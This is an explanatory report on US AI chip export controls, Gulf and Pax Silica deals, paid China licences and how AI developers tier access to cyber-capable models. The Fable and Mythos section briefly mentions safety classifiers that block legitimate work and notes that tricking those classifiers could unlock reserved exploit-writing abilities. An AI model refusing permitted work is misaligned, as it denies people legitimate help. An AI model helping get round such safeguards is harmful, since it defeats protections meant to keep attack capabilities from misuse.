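The bureau mainly argued that buyers had got around controls that covered only a few countries. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. A worldwide licence requirement would show officials where large numbers of chips were going and let them attach conditions. The bureau also wanted the biggest training clusters to be in places with a low risk of theft, so that officials could learn about the dangers of each generation of models before its weights spread. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds that the rule was meant to keep most AI data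 centres in the United States and allied countries.

Nvidia and other companies opposed the rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. They would have lost sales, perhaps to Chinese suppliers, in any middle country that reached its cap. The Trump administration later called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

Allies objected to how the United States ranked them. Ten members of the European Union were in the exempt group and 17 were not, although goods and companies normally move freely within the EU. A Spanish company could have bought chips for Madrid without a licence but would have needed American permission to send them to Lisbon, even though Portugal was a founding member of NATO. In January 2025, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the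 United States and not a security risk.

The allies had a good case, because Washington never explained how Spain protected chips better than Portugal did. The practical harm is harder to judge, since Portugal might not have wanted more than 50,000 chips by 2027 outside approved companies, which could have brought in many more. The uniform cap is harder to defend, because it gave India, with over 1.4 billion people, the same allowance as Iceland, with about 400,000. A cap based on population or on a country's record of stopping smugglers would have been fairer, but the bureau would have had to justify a separate figure for every government.

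### Abandoned in 2025 and repealed in 2026

The rule took effect in January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement but gave no timetable, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*. At the same time, it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The United States thus dropped the caps on its partners' purchases of American chips while warning them against the main Chinese alternative.

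An American agency repeals a rule by publishing another rule that removes it from the Code of Federal Regulations. If the agency only decides not to enforce the rule, its obligations remain law, and a later official could in principle reverse that decision without drafting a new rule.

The Commerce Department's announcement left it unclear whether the Diffusion Rule had been repealed. In the web version, the department wrote that it had "announced" the repeal, but in a PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to rule on the matter. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a year after the announcement, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet final, but concluded that the non-enforcement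 policy was itself a rule because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for a whole industry. Agencies must send new rules to both houses of Congress, which can vote them down. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the bureau had not sent this one, which left the policy's own legal standing in doubt.

The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied. Foreign governments knew that the caps were no longer in use, but had no new rules for planning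 data centres that might take years to build.

### Smuggling

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, nearly three times the total that the Diffusion Rule would have let unapproved companies in a middle-tier country import under licence over three years.

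Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first acknowledged that its advanced chips were being smuggled to China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senators of both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

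Huang's admission is strong evidence that smuggling occurs, because Nvidia had a commercial interest in denying it. But he gave no figure for the number of chips, and his admission doesn't show how much Nvidia could have done to prevent smuggling, since a manufacturer can check its direct customer more easily than the companies that later buy or rent the equipment.

The Diffusion Rule might have made smuggling harder, but its small-order exemption applied to each buyer, so a smuggler with 50 front companies in middle countries could have tried to import 85,000 chips a year without a licence. The bureau tried to prevent this by excluding sales through distributors from the exemption and requiring suppliers to report their shipments. Those measures would have worked only if officials had checked whether the buyers were genuine.

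A Chinese company can also rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet, without smuggling anything. The chips stay where the exporter sent them. Until late 2026, American rules were much less clear about such rentals than about shipments to China.

### The rules since November 2026

A single rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than to the bureau. The new rule dropped the list of 18 exempt countries, the national caps and the control on model weights.

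Exporting advanced chips again requires a licence for the groups of countries the 2023 rule covered, including China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Washington has since allowed some sales to China in return for payment. The new rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass chips on. Suppliers can sell to qualifying American-owned companies in those five countries without a licence, but must report the sales. This makes it easier for a qualifying American cloud company in Malaysia to get chips than for its local competitors.

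The rule's other main target is rented computing power. A supplier now needs a licence, whatever the country, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. This limit equals only about 760 of the high-end chips in the earlier example, and data centres that work together as one system count as one. Operators that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future supplies. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be contested. The rule is already in force, though companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

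Under these rules, the German and Portuguese companies could each order their 30,000 chips without a licence, provided they did not rent too many of them to Chinese customers. This is an improvement for Portugal, which was in the middle group in January 2025. Singapore was in the same group, but a Singaporean company now needs a licence even for an order that the old small-order exemption would have covered.

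## What do countries give in return for access?

American officials never enforced the national chip caps of January 2025. From May 2025 they negotiated with individual governments instead, and later formed a wider group of partners around the AI supply chain. The resulting deals are hard to compare because export licences have legal force while joint declarations usually don't, and many of the largest figures come from plans or unnamed sources.

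### The Emirati campus

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first data centre of 1 gigawatt. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, would head a consortium with American partners under a new framework between the two governments.

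The Emirates accepted conditions on security and investment. American companies would operate the data centres and use them to sell cloud services to the region. The Emirati government promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being passed on. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

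G42 had already made its main concession on China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. It then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. These promises bound only G42, and the Emirates went on trading heavily with China.

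A few years earlier, the Emirates had refused a similar demand. The United States had offered it F-35 fighters but wanted assurances about Huawei's equipment in its phone networks, among other conditions. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021, days after ordering 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale was a good alternative to the F-35, whereas G42 had no comparable substitute for American AI chips in 2023. Replacing one company's servers is also easier than rebuilding a country's phone networks.

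Chips arrived more slowly than the announcement suggested. In May 2025, press reports citing unnamed sources described a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. By October, the US commerce secretary was reportedly holding back licences until the Emirates finalised its investments in the United States. American companies got licences first. Microsoft said it had received approval in September for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's best chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

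The 35,000 GB300s were about a third of G42's reported share for a single year. A rack of 72 draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips would need about 65 megawatts before cooling, a little over 1 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity.

By December 2026 builders had finished two buildings, which will provide the first 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes them as entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal operation. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) also reports that the developer was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

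Hosting American computing power has brought the Emirates military risk as well as chips. In 2026 Iran named the campus project as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Emirates now intends to replace the single ten-square-mile site with smaller, fortified ones.

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, an AI company launched in May 2025, the same week as the Emirati deal. Nvidia said it would sell HUMAIN 18,000 GB300s at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years. In November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, the two governments signed an AI partnership. The Commerce Department then authorised HUMAIN to buy as many chips as G42, on similar conditions.

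The visit covered much more than AI. Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, while Trump agreed to sell it F-35s and named it a major non-NATO ally. Nobody outside the talks can say how much of the investment was pledged in return for chips, and pledges of this size often include projects that investors would have funded anyway.

In September 2026, HUMAIN planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The company said it was on schedule despite the war with Iran. Its plans are larger than the Emirati campus, but there is firmer evidence that the campus is being built.

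### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals took months of negotiation between senior officials. The administration wanted a more standard way to sell American AI abroad, so Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, offered exports to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

Companies apply in groups, and each group proposes a complete package. It must include chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, as well as AI models, systems for preparing data, security measures, and applications for a field such as health care or farming. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the government support they want. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments. Successful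 groups can then seek federal loans, loan guarantees, investment, insurance against political risk, and money for feasibility studies.

A selected package still needs an export licence if it is going to a country whose buyers need licences for advanced chips, and officials can attach conditions to that licence.

Companies apply to the programme, so foreign governments do not join as members, but some have agreed to support its aims. Japan and South Korea, for example, signed technology memoranda with the United States in October 2025 that include cooperation on exporting AI hardware, models and software. In February 2026 the administration added an initiative to include leading companies from partner countries in the American packages.

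A buyer's obligations come from its contracts, any loan agreement and the terms of the export licence, since Trump's order doesn't list promises that a buyer must make. The buyer may not have to give up Chinese technology unless one of those documents requires it.

Even so, the package could give the United States more leverage later. A health ministry that buys only chips can change its AI model without replacing its data centre, but one that buys the data centre, cloud service, model and hospital software together may have to replace several of them at once. Switching would therefore cost it more, unless local companies in the package can keep the system running with another supplier.

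### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chip-making to data centres. The United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India, Finland and Sweden had also joined by June 2026.

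The State Department announced ten more signatories at a summit that month, MLex reported. They included Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. The European Union also signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the total at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Another declaration at the summit, on the opportunities of AI, had 35 signatories, which is why some accounts give the larger number.

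Members of Pax Silica promised little that anyone could enforce. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the European Commission called the founding declaration a political statement without legal force. It also repeats a Euronews report that France saw the group as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The United States was no more bound than the other members. According to Azernews, the declaration's passage on technology says the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". This commits them only to try, so a member that was refused a model or a shipment of chips could not claim a breach on that basis alone.

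The practical benefits have been small so far. Bean, who supports Pax Silica, found few tangible results by August 2026. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reported $50 million in American aid, a training scheme with Stanford University and a project called Pax Pass to speed AI goods through ports. Bean notes that Pax Pass, which starts in Panama, would track shipments in real time and so could also help officials enforce export controls. Much of the larger funding would come from partners, through a proposed Pax Silica fund that would draw on Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirati fund Mubadala.

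The Philippines offered 4,000 acres for an industrial zone with AI data centres and factories. The project has met strong opposition at home. Tens of thousands of people protested against it in November 2026, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

Washington also began to ask for exclusive loyalty. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chip-makers need, joined Pax Silica in June and then joined a rival Chinese AI framework. In August, Reuters obtained an undated draft letter from US officials telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement that they could not belong to both. It includes the warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc 2026, *Pax Silica*). The State Department would not comment, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would change it first.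 The draft is good evidence of what some officials wanted, but not that any member agreed.

On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, which the State Department listed as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agreed on two broad categories to protect: sensitive technology, including the knowledge and materials needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and digital platforms. They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

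These promises are more specific than those of December 2025, but they still let each government decide what to restrict. The signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits (凤凰网, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*, 2026). CoCom, by contrast, had common lists and a veto. According to the same Chinese news report, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, although some EU members feared that the declaration's broad language would restrict their own technology policy.

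### Has membership brought better access?

Membership in Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, did not protect countries from the American restrictions of June 2026. Britain, Japan and Australia had belonged for six months when their users lost access to two Anthropic models. The EU and several European governments signed while the restrictions were still in force. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* observed in July that they had joined even as the White House limited their access to frontier models. When Anthropic reopened the more widely used model on 1 July, it did so to foreign customers in general, without giving members earlier access.

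The EU was then still hoping to get Mythos, the more restricted of the two models, through talks with Anthropic. A Commission spokesperson said that in the meantime it had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model. Europeans were therefore not shut out of every advanced system, but there is no sign that they owed this access to Pax Silica. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates, which had joined Pax Silica in January, told Axios that trusted partners should help design controls instead of having them "imposed".

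Membership in Pax Silica also made little difference to chip rules. Singapore helped found the group and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days later, the Commerce Department published the rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Chips going to the Emirates and Qatar need licences too. Those going to Canada do not, although Canada is not a member, an absence Bean lists among the criticisms of the group. A country's record on smuggling and its ties to China seem to matter more to licensing officials than whether it has joined.

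Membership could still help in ways that are hard to observe. A member may hear about a restriction earlier, or have an official to call when one of its companies has trouble with a licence. The working groups might also make the promise of access firmer. But a government that joined to get better models had received no visible return by late 2026. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

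### Paid chip licences for China

The United States also sold access to its main rival. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China, a chip designed to be weak enough to comply with earlier export rules. In July officials said they would approve sales, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. The government published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them.

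In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers and raised the payment to 25 per cent. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, the same as the high-end chips in the earlier Diffusion Rule examples. Nvidia's newest chips were already much more powerful.

Under a Commerce Department rule of January 2026, officials would consider each application individually instead of refusing by default. The seller had to show that American customers would not have to wait longer for chips, and the processing power it shipped to China in any product could not exceed half of what it had shipped to the United States. The Chinese buyer could not use the chips for military purposes and needed procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.

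The testing requirement gives the United States a way to collect the payment, as well as serving a security purpose. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, but they must now enter the United States for testing before going to China. A day after announcing the rule, the administration put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting most that stay in the country. If Nvidia imports H200s worth $100 million for sale to China, it owes $25 million in tariffs.

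This arrangement avoids some legal problems of the original deal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for processing export licences. An import tariff is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. A challenger could argue that the government requires the chips to enter the country and then taxes almost only those that leave again. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a harbour fee on exports, despite its label, because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services a ship used. But that case concerned a charge on exports, so it does not settle whether a tariff collected when the chips enter the country would survive. Nvidia, the most obvious challenger, has little reason to sue over a payment that opens a large market to it.

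China's government wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips and held up the first H200 orders. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. Under the rule of November 2026, each sale to China still needs an American licence, and Beijing can still block it.

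### What each side gave and received

| Arrangement | Given to the United States | Given by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates and G42 | Removal of Chinese hardware from G42; security and reporting rules; promised investment in American data centres | Licences for American operators and for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42; first 200 megawatts built but not yet in normal operation |
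| Saudi Arabia and HUMAIN | Security and reporting rules; a general investment pledge of almost $1 trillion | Licences for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents; fighters and closer defence ties in the same round of talks |
| American AI Exports Program | Purchases of American packages; no standard political promise | Possible loans, insurance and other support for the sale |
| Pax Silica | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains and technology security; land in the Philippines | $50 million in aid, training and a promise to try to provide access |
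| H20 and H200 sales to China | A share of sales revenue, later a 25 per cent tariff, paid by the seller | Permission to sell older chips to approved customers |

G42's break with Chinese suppliers is the concession most clearly due to American control over access. The company gave up something valuable, its chief executive said it had to choose, and American investment followed. The security and reporting requirements are also directly tied to access, because the Commerce Department made them conditions of the licences. Officials can refuse the next shipment if a company breaks them.

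The Emirati investments had more than one cause. The UAE had announced a plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States in March 2025, before the campus deal, and its funds were already buying into American AI companies because they expected to make money. If the reports about the delayed licences are right, American control over chips probably made the UAE commit to particular projects sooner, but it does not account for the whole $1.4 trillion. It is even harder to tell how much chips influenced the Saudi pledge, because Saudi Arabia was also seeking fighter jets and American protection.

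Most Pax Silica members would have had good reasons to join even if the United States had no power over AI models. Japan and South Korea want mineral supplies that China cannot cut off, Kazakhstan wants buyers for its minerals, and the Philippines wants investment and American support in its disputes with China. European governments may have hoped that signing would improve their access, but the text required little of them and left their laws unchanged. Agreeing to the demand that members stay out of China's framework would be a much bigger concession. If countries agree mainly to keep access to American chips and models, that will be better evidence of leverage than the signatures so far.

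China also had some leverage over the United States. The American government can charge for the sales only because it can forbid them, but an American company makes the payment, though it may pass part of the cost on to its customers. China made no comparable policy concession for the H200. It had regained access to the H20 partly by controlling the supply of rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed. When Washington agreed to resume H20 sales in July 2025, the commerce secretary linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exporting the magnets.

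## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

The US government uses export licences to control who can buy American chips, but AI companies run the checks on who can use a finished model. The companies also chose their own partners until July 2026, when *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US government had begun to approve their lists of partners. Anthropic and OpenAI look at an applicant's country, owners, identity, organisation and purpose, and then at how it uses the model.

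### Country and ownership

AI companies consider an applicant's country first because it can end the application immediately. Anthropic does not serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could still sign up for Anthropic's services through a subsidiary in another country. That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excluded any organisation controlled through ownership from an unsupported country, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

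Anthropic's rule would exclude a Singapore firm, for example, if a Beijing company owned 60 per cent of it. If the stake were 40 per cent, the firm would pass the percentage test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Beijing company controlled it in another way, such as by appointing most of its directors. The rule applies to owners, not employees, so it does not exclude a Chinese citizen who works for a German company.

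The US government had applied a similar test to chip exports since 2023, but Anthropic adopted its own voluntarily. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales in this way. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these companies would train competing models on its models' answers, so the rule protects Anthropic's business as well as American security.

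### Identity, purpose and monitoring

Anthropic verifies identity only in some cases, such as when a customer wants certain capabilities. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. These details help show that the organisation exists, but a registration number doesn't show who the ultimate owner is.

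For its cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, OpenAI also requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to use the account. It asks organisations about their security skills and planned work, and considers whether they could also make other people's systems safer. Signing a large contract does not guarantee approval.

Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. A stated purpose is hard to verify, because a defender and an attacker look for the same flaws. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

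Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control after they approve a user. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals fewer restrictions, but members must generally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI accepts requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses on an approved list.

Monitoring creates a risk for foreign customers. If a bank in Frankfurt uses an American company's model to search its software for flaws, the company may end up with a record of weaknesses that the bank has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data on cloud infrastructure they control, which would reduce the risk.

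### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model can find software flaws and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break into computer systems. British government testers found that the model solved 73 per cent of their expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

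The 12 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. Partners could use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

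All 12 launch partners are headquartered in the United States. They make much of the software that other organisations depend on, so a fix from Microsoft can protect a hospital in Nairobi if the hospital installs it. Independent security researchers did not get access to the model.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

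The American order of 12 June interrupted the expansion, which resumed in July. In August, Anthropic began offering the successor model, Mythos 5, through its partners' security products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* explains that hospitals, banks and utilities can use it through tools for detecting threats and responding to attacks. A hospital can benefit from the model without specialists who know how to run it, but it depends on both Anthropic and the company that sells the tool.

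### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to more people but varied what they could do. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme is now part of Daybreak, which has three levels:

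| Level | Who can get it | General models | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some others; generally standard safeguards on the newest | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals, including on GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

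Standard users can already review code for security problems and fix them. Blue is meant for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Red members can also develop exploits and carry out authorised break-ins to test a system.

Independent researchers get less from Daybreak than its broad admission suggests. They can apply for Blue, but Blue membership alone doesn't change the safeguards they face on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. They can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few individuals may have it as an exception. Small organisations may also struggle to pay. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies, without promising them funding or access.

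Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its Cyber Verification Program has two levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access. Security professionals can apply if the safeguards interrupt their work.

### Fable and Mythos

Fable is the public variant of Mythos. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the two are identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

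The difference comes from classifiers, automated filters that examine requests and can interrupt the model's work. Suppose an engineer uses Fable to find a flaw in a program's source code and write a fix, which Anthropic allows. If she then asks for an exploit to prove that the flaw is dangerous, a classifier may stop the request. A colleague with approved access to Mythos can get the exploit, as long as it falls within his permitted work.

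Anthropic can also make its public product stronger or weaker without training a new model. In September 2026 it said its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and filters that block legitimate work can drive customers away.

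This way of tiering depends on the filters, because someone who tricks Fable's classifiers may get abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos users. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Fable 5 was in public use by 12 June. Anthropic may have been able to release it that soon because it blocked a broad range of cybersecurity work, which is easier than telling legitimate requests from malicious ones.

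### Why give defenders better access first?

If everyone got a powerful model on the same day, attackers would have an advantage. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while a software company has to write a fix, test it and persuade its customers to install it. Testing takes time, but skipping it is risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

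In a 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, researchers proposed "differential access", or shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, restrict riskier ones to vetted defenders and limit the most dangerous to a few. They also proposed giving early access to a small group of organisations whose software many others rely on, much as Anthropic did a year later.

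The head start is short. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having similar models, if it does not have them already.

Ee and Kraprayoon, two researchers behind the 2025 proposal, argue in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a good plan for using the time gained by restricting access. Hospitals, ports and water companies often run old systems and cannot afford many security specialists, so access to a better model may not help them much. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools suited to such organisations and send engineers to install them. They compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which saves few lives in the long run unless someone uses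 the time to make and distribute a vaccine.

The R Street Institute, another American think tank, doubts that tiers are the best defence. It argues that AI has not changed the basic task, which is to find and fix flaws before attackers use them. That is a good reason to spend more on repairs but a weaker one to abandon early access, since organisations that get a model first can start repairs sooner.

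### Did early access improve security?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of publicly disclosed software flaws, provides the best evidence. It compares 13 Glasswing members (the launch partners and IBM) with Chinese and Russian technology companies that could not join. Comparing how much each group changed after the launch is meant to remove trends that affected both.

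Members more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded companies, an increase of about 36 flaws per company per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported to them. Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, who can learn from a published flaw and strike customers who have not updated. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of members' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese companies.

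The share fell because companies disclosed more flaws, while the number that attackers exploited stayed the same. If attackers exploit 14 flaws, for example, the share is 1.4 per cent when companies disclose 1,000 flaws and 0.7 per cent when they disclose 2,000. Early access therefore helped members find and fix more flaws without visibly helping attackers, but the study doesn't show that it reduced attacks in the first months. It may do so later, if attackers would otherwise have found some of the repaired flaws.

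There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic chose the members, and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Mosk's count includes only disclosed flaws, and Anthropic's partners had not yet disclosed most of the more than 10,000 serious flaws they reported finding within weeks. The count also doesn't show whether customers installed the fixes.

Some of the benefit spread beyond the members. Outside researchers, who are often paid for each flaw they report, faced new competition from the members' staff. Researchers who had worked only on members' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

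### Who loses from private vetting?

Anthropic had security reasons for starting Glasswing with some of the largest technology companies, but the choice also favoured companies that were already dominant. They could advertise safer products while smaller competitors waited, and a start-up can't easily show that an attack on it would affect 100 million people. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in the expanded programme would be about 0.1 per cent of it.

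Developers also stand to gain from limits on access. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can use without passing the companies' vetting. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to hold back competitors. The companies would profit from restrictions on these models whether or not their warnings are right.

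Poorer countries have had little direct access. Of the 14 countries on the Financial Times list, only India is not rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most of the world's governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity. It adds that officials without access lack the information they need to prepare for attacks that use such models. Fixes to widely used software help these countries too, but companies like Microsoft won't repair software built for a single government, such as an old tax system written by a local contractor.

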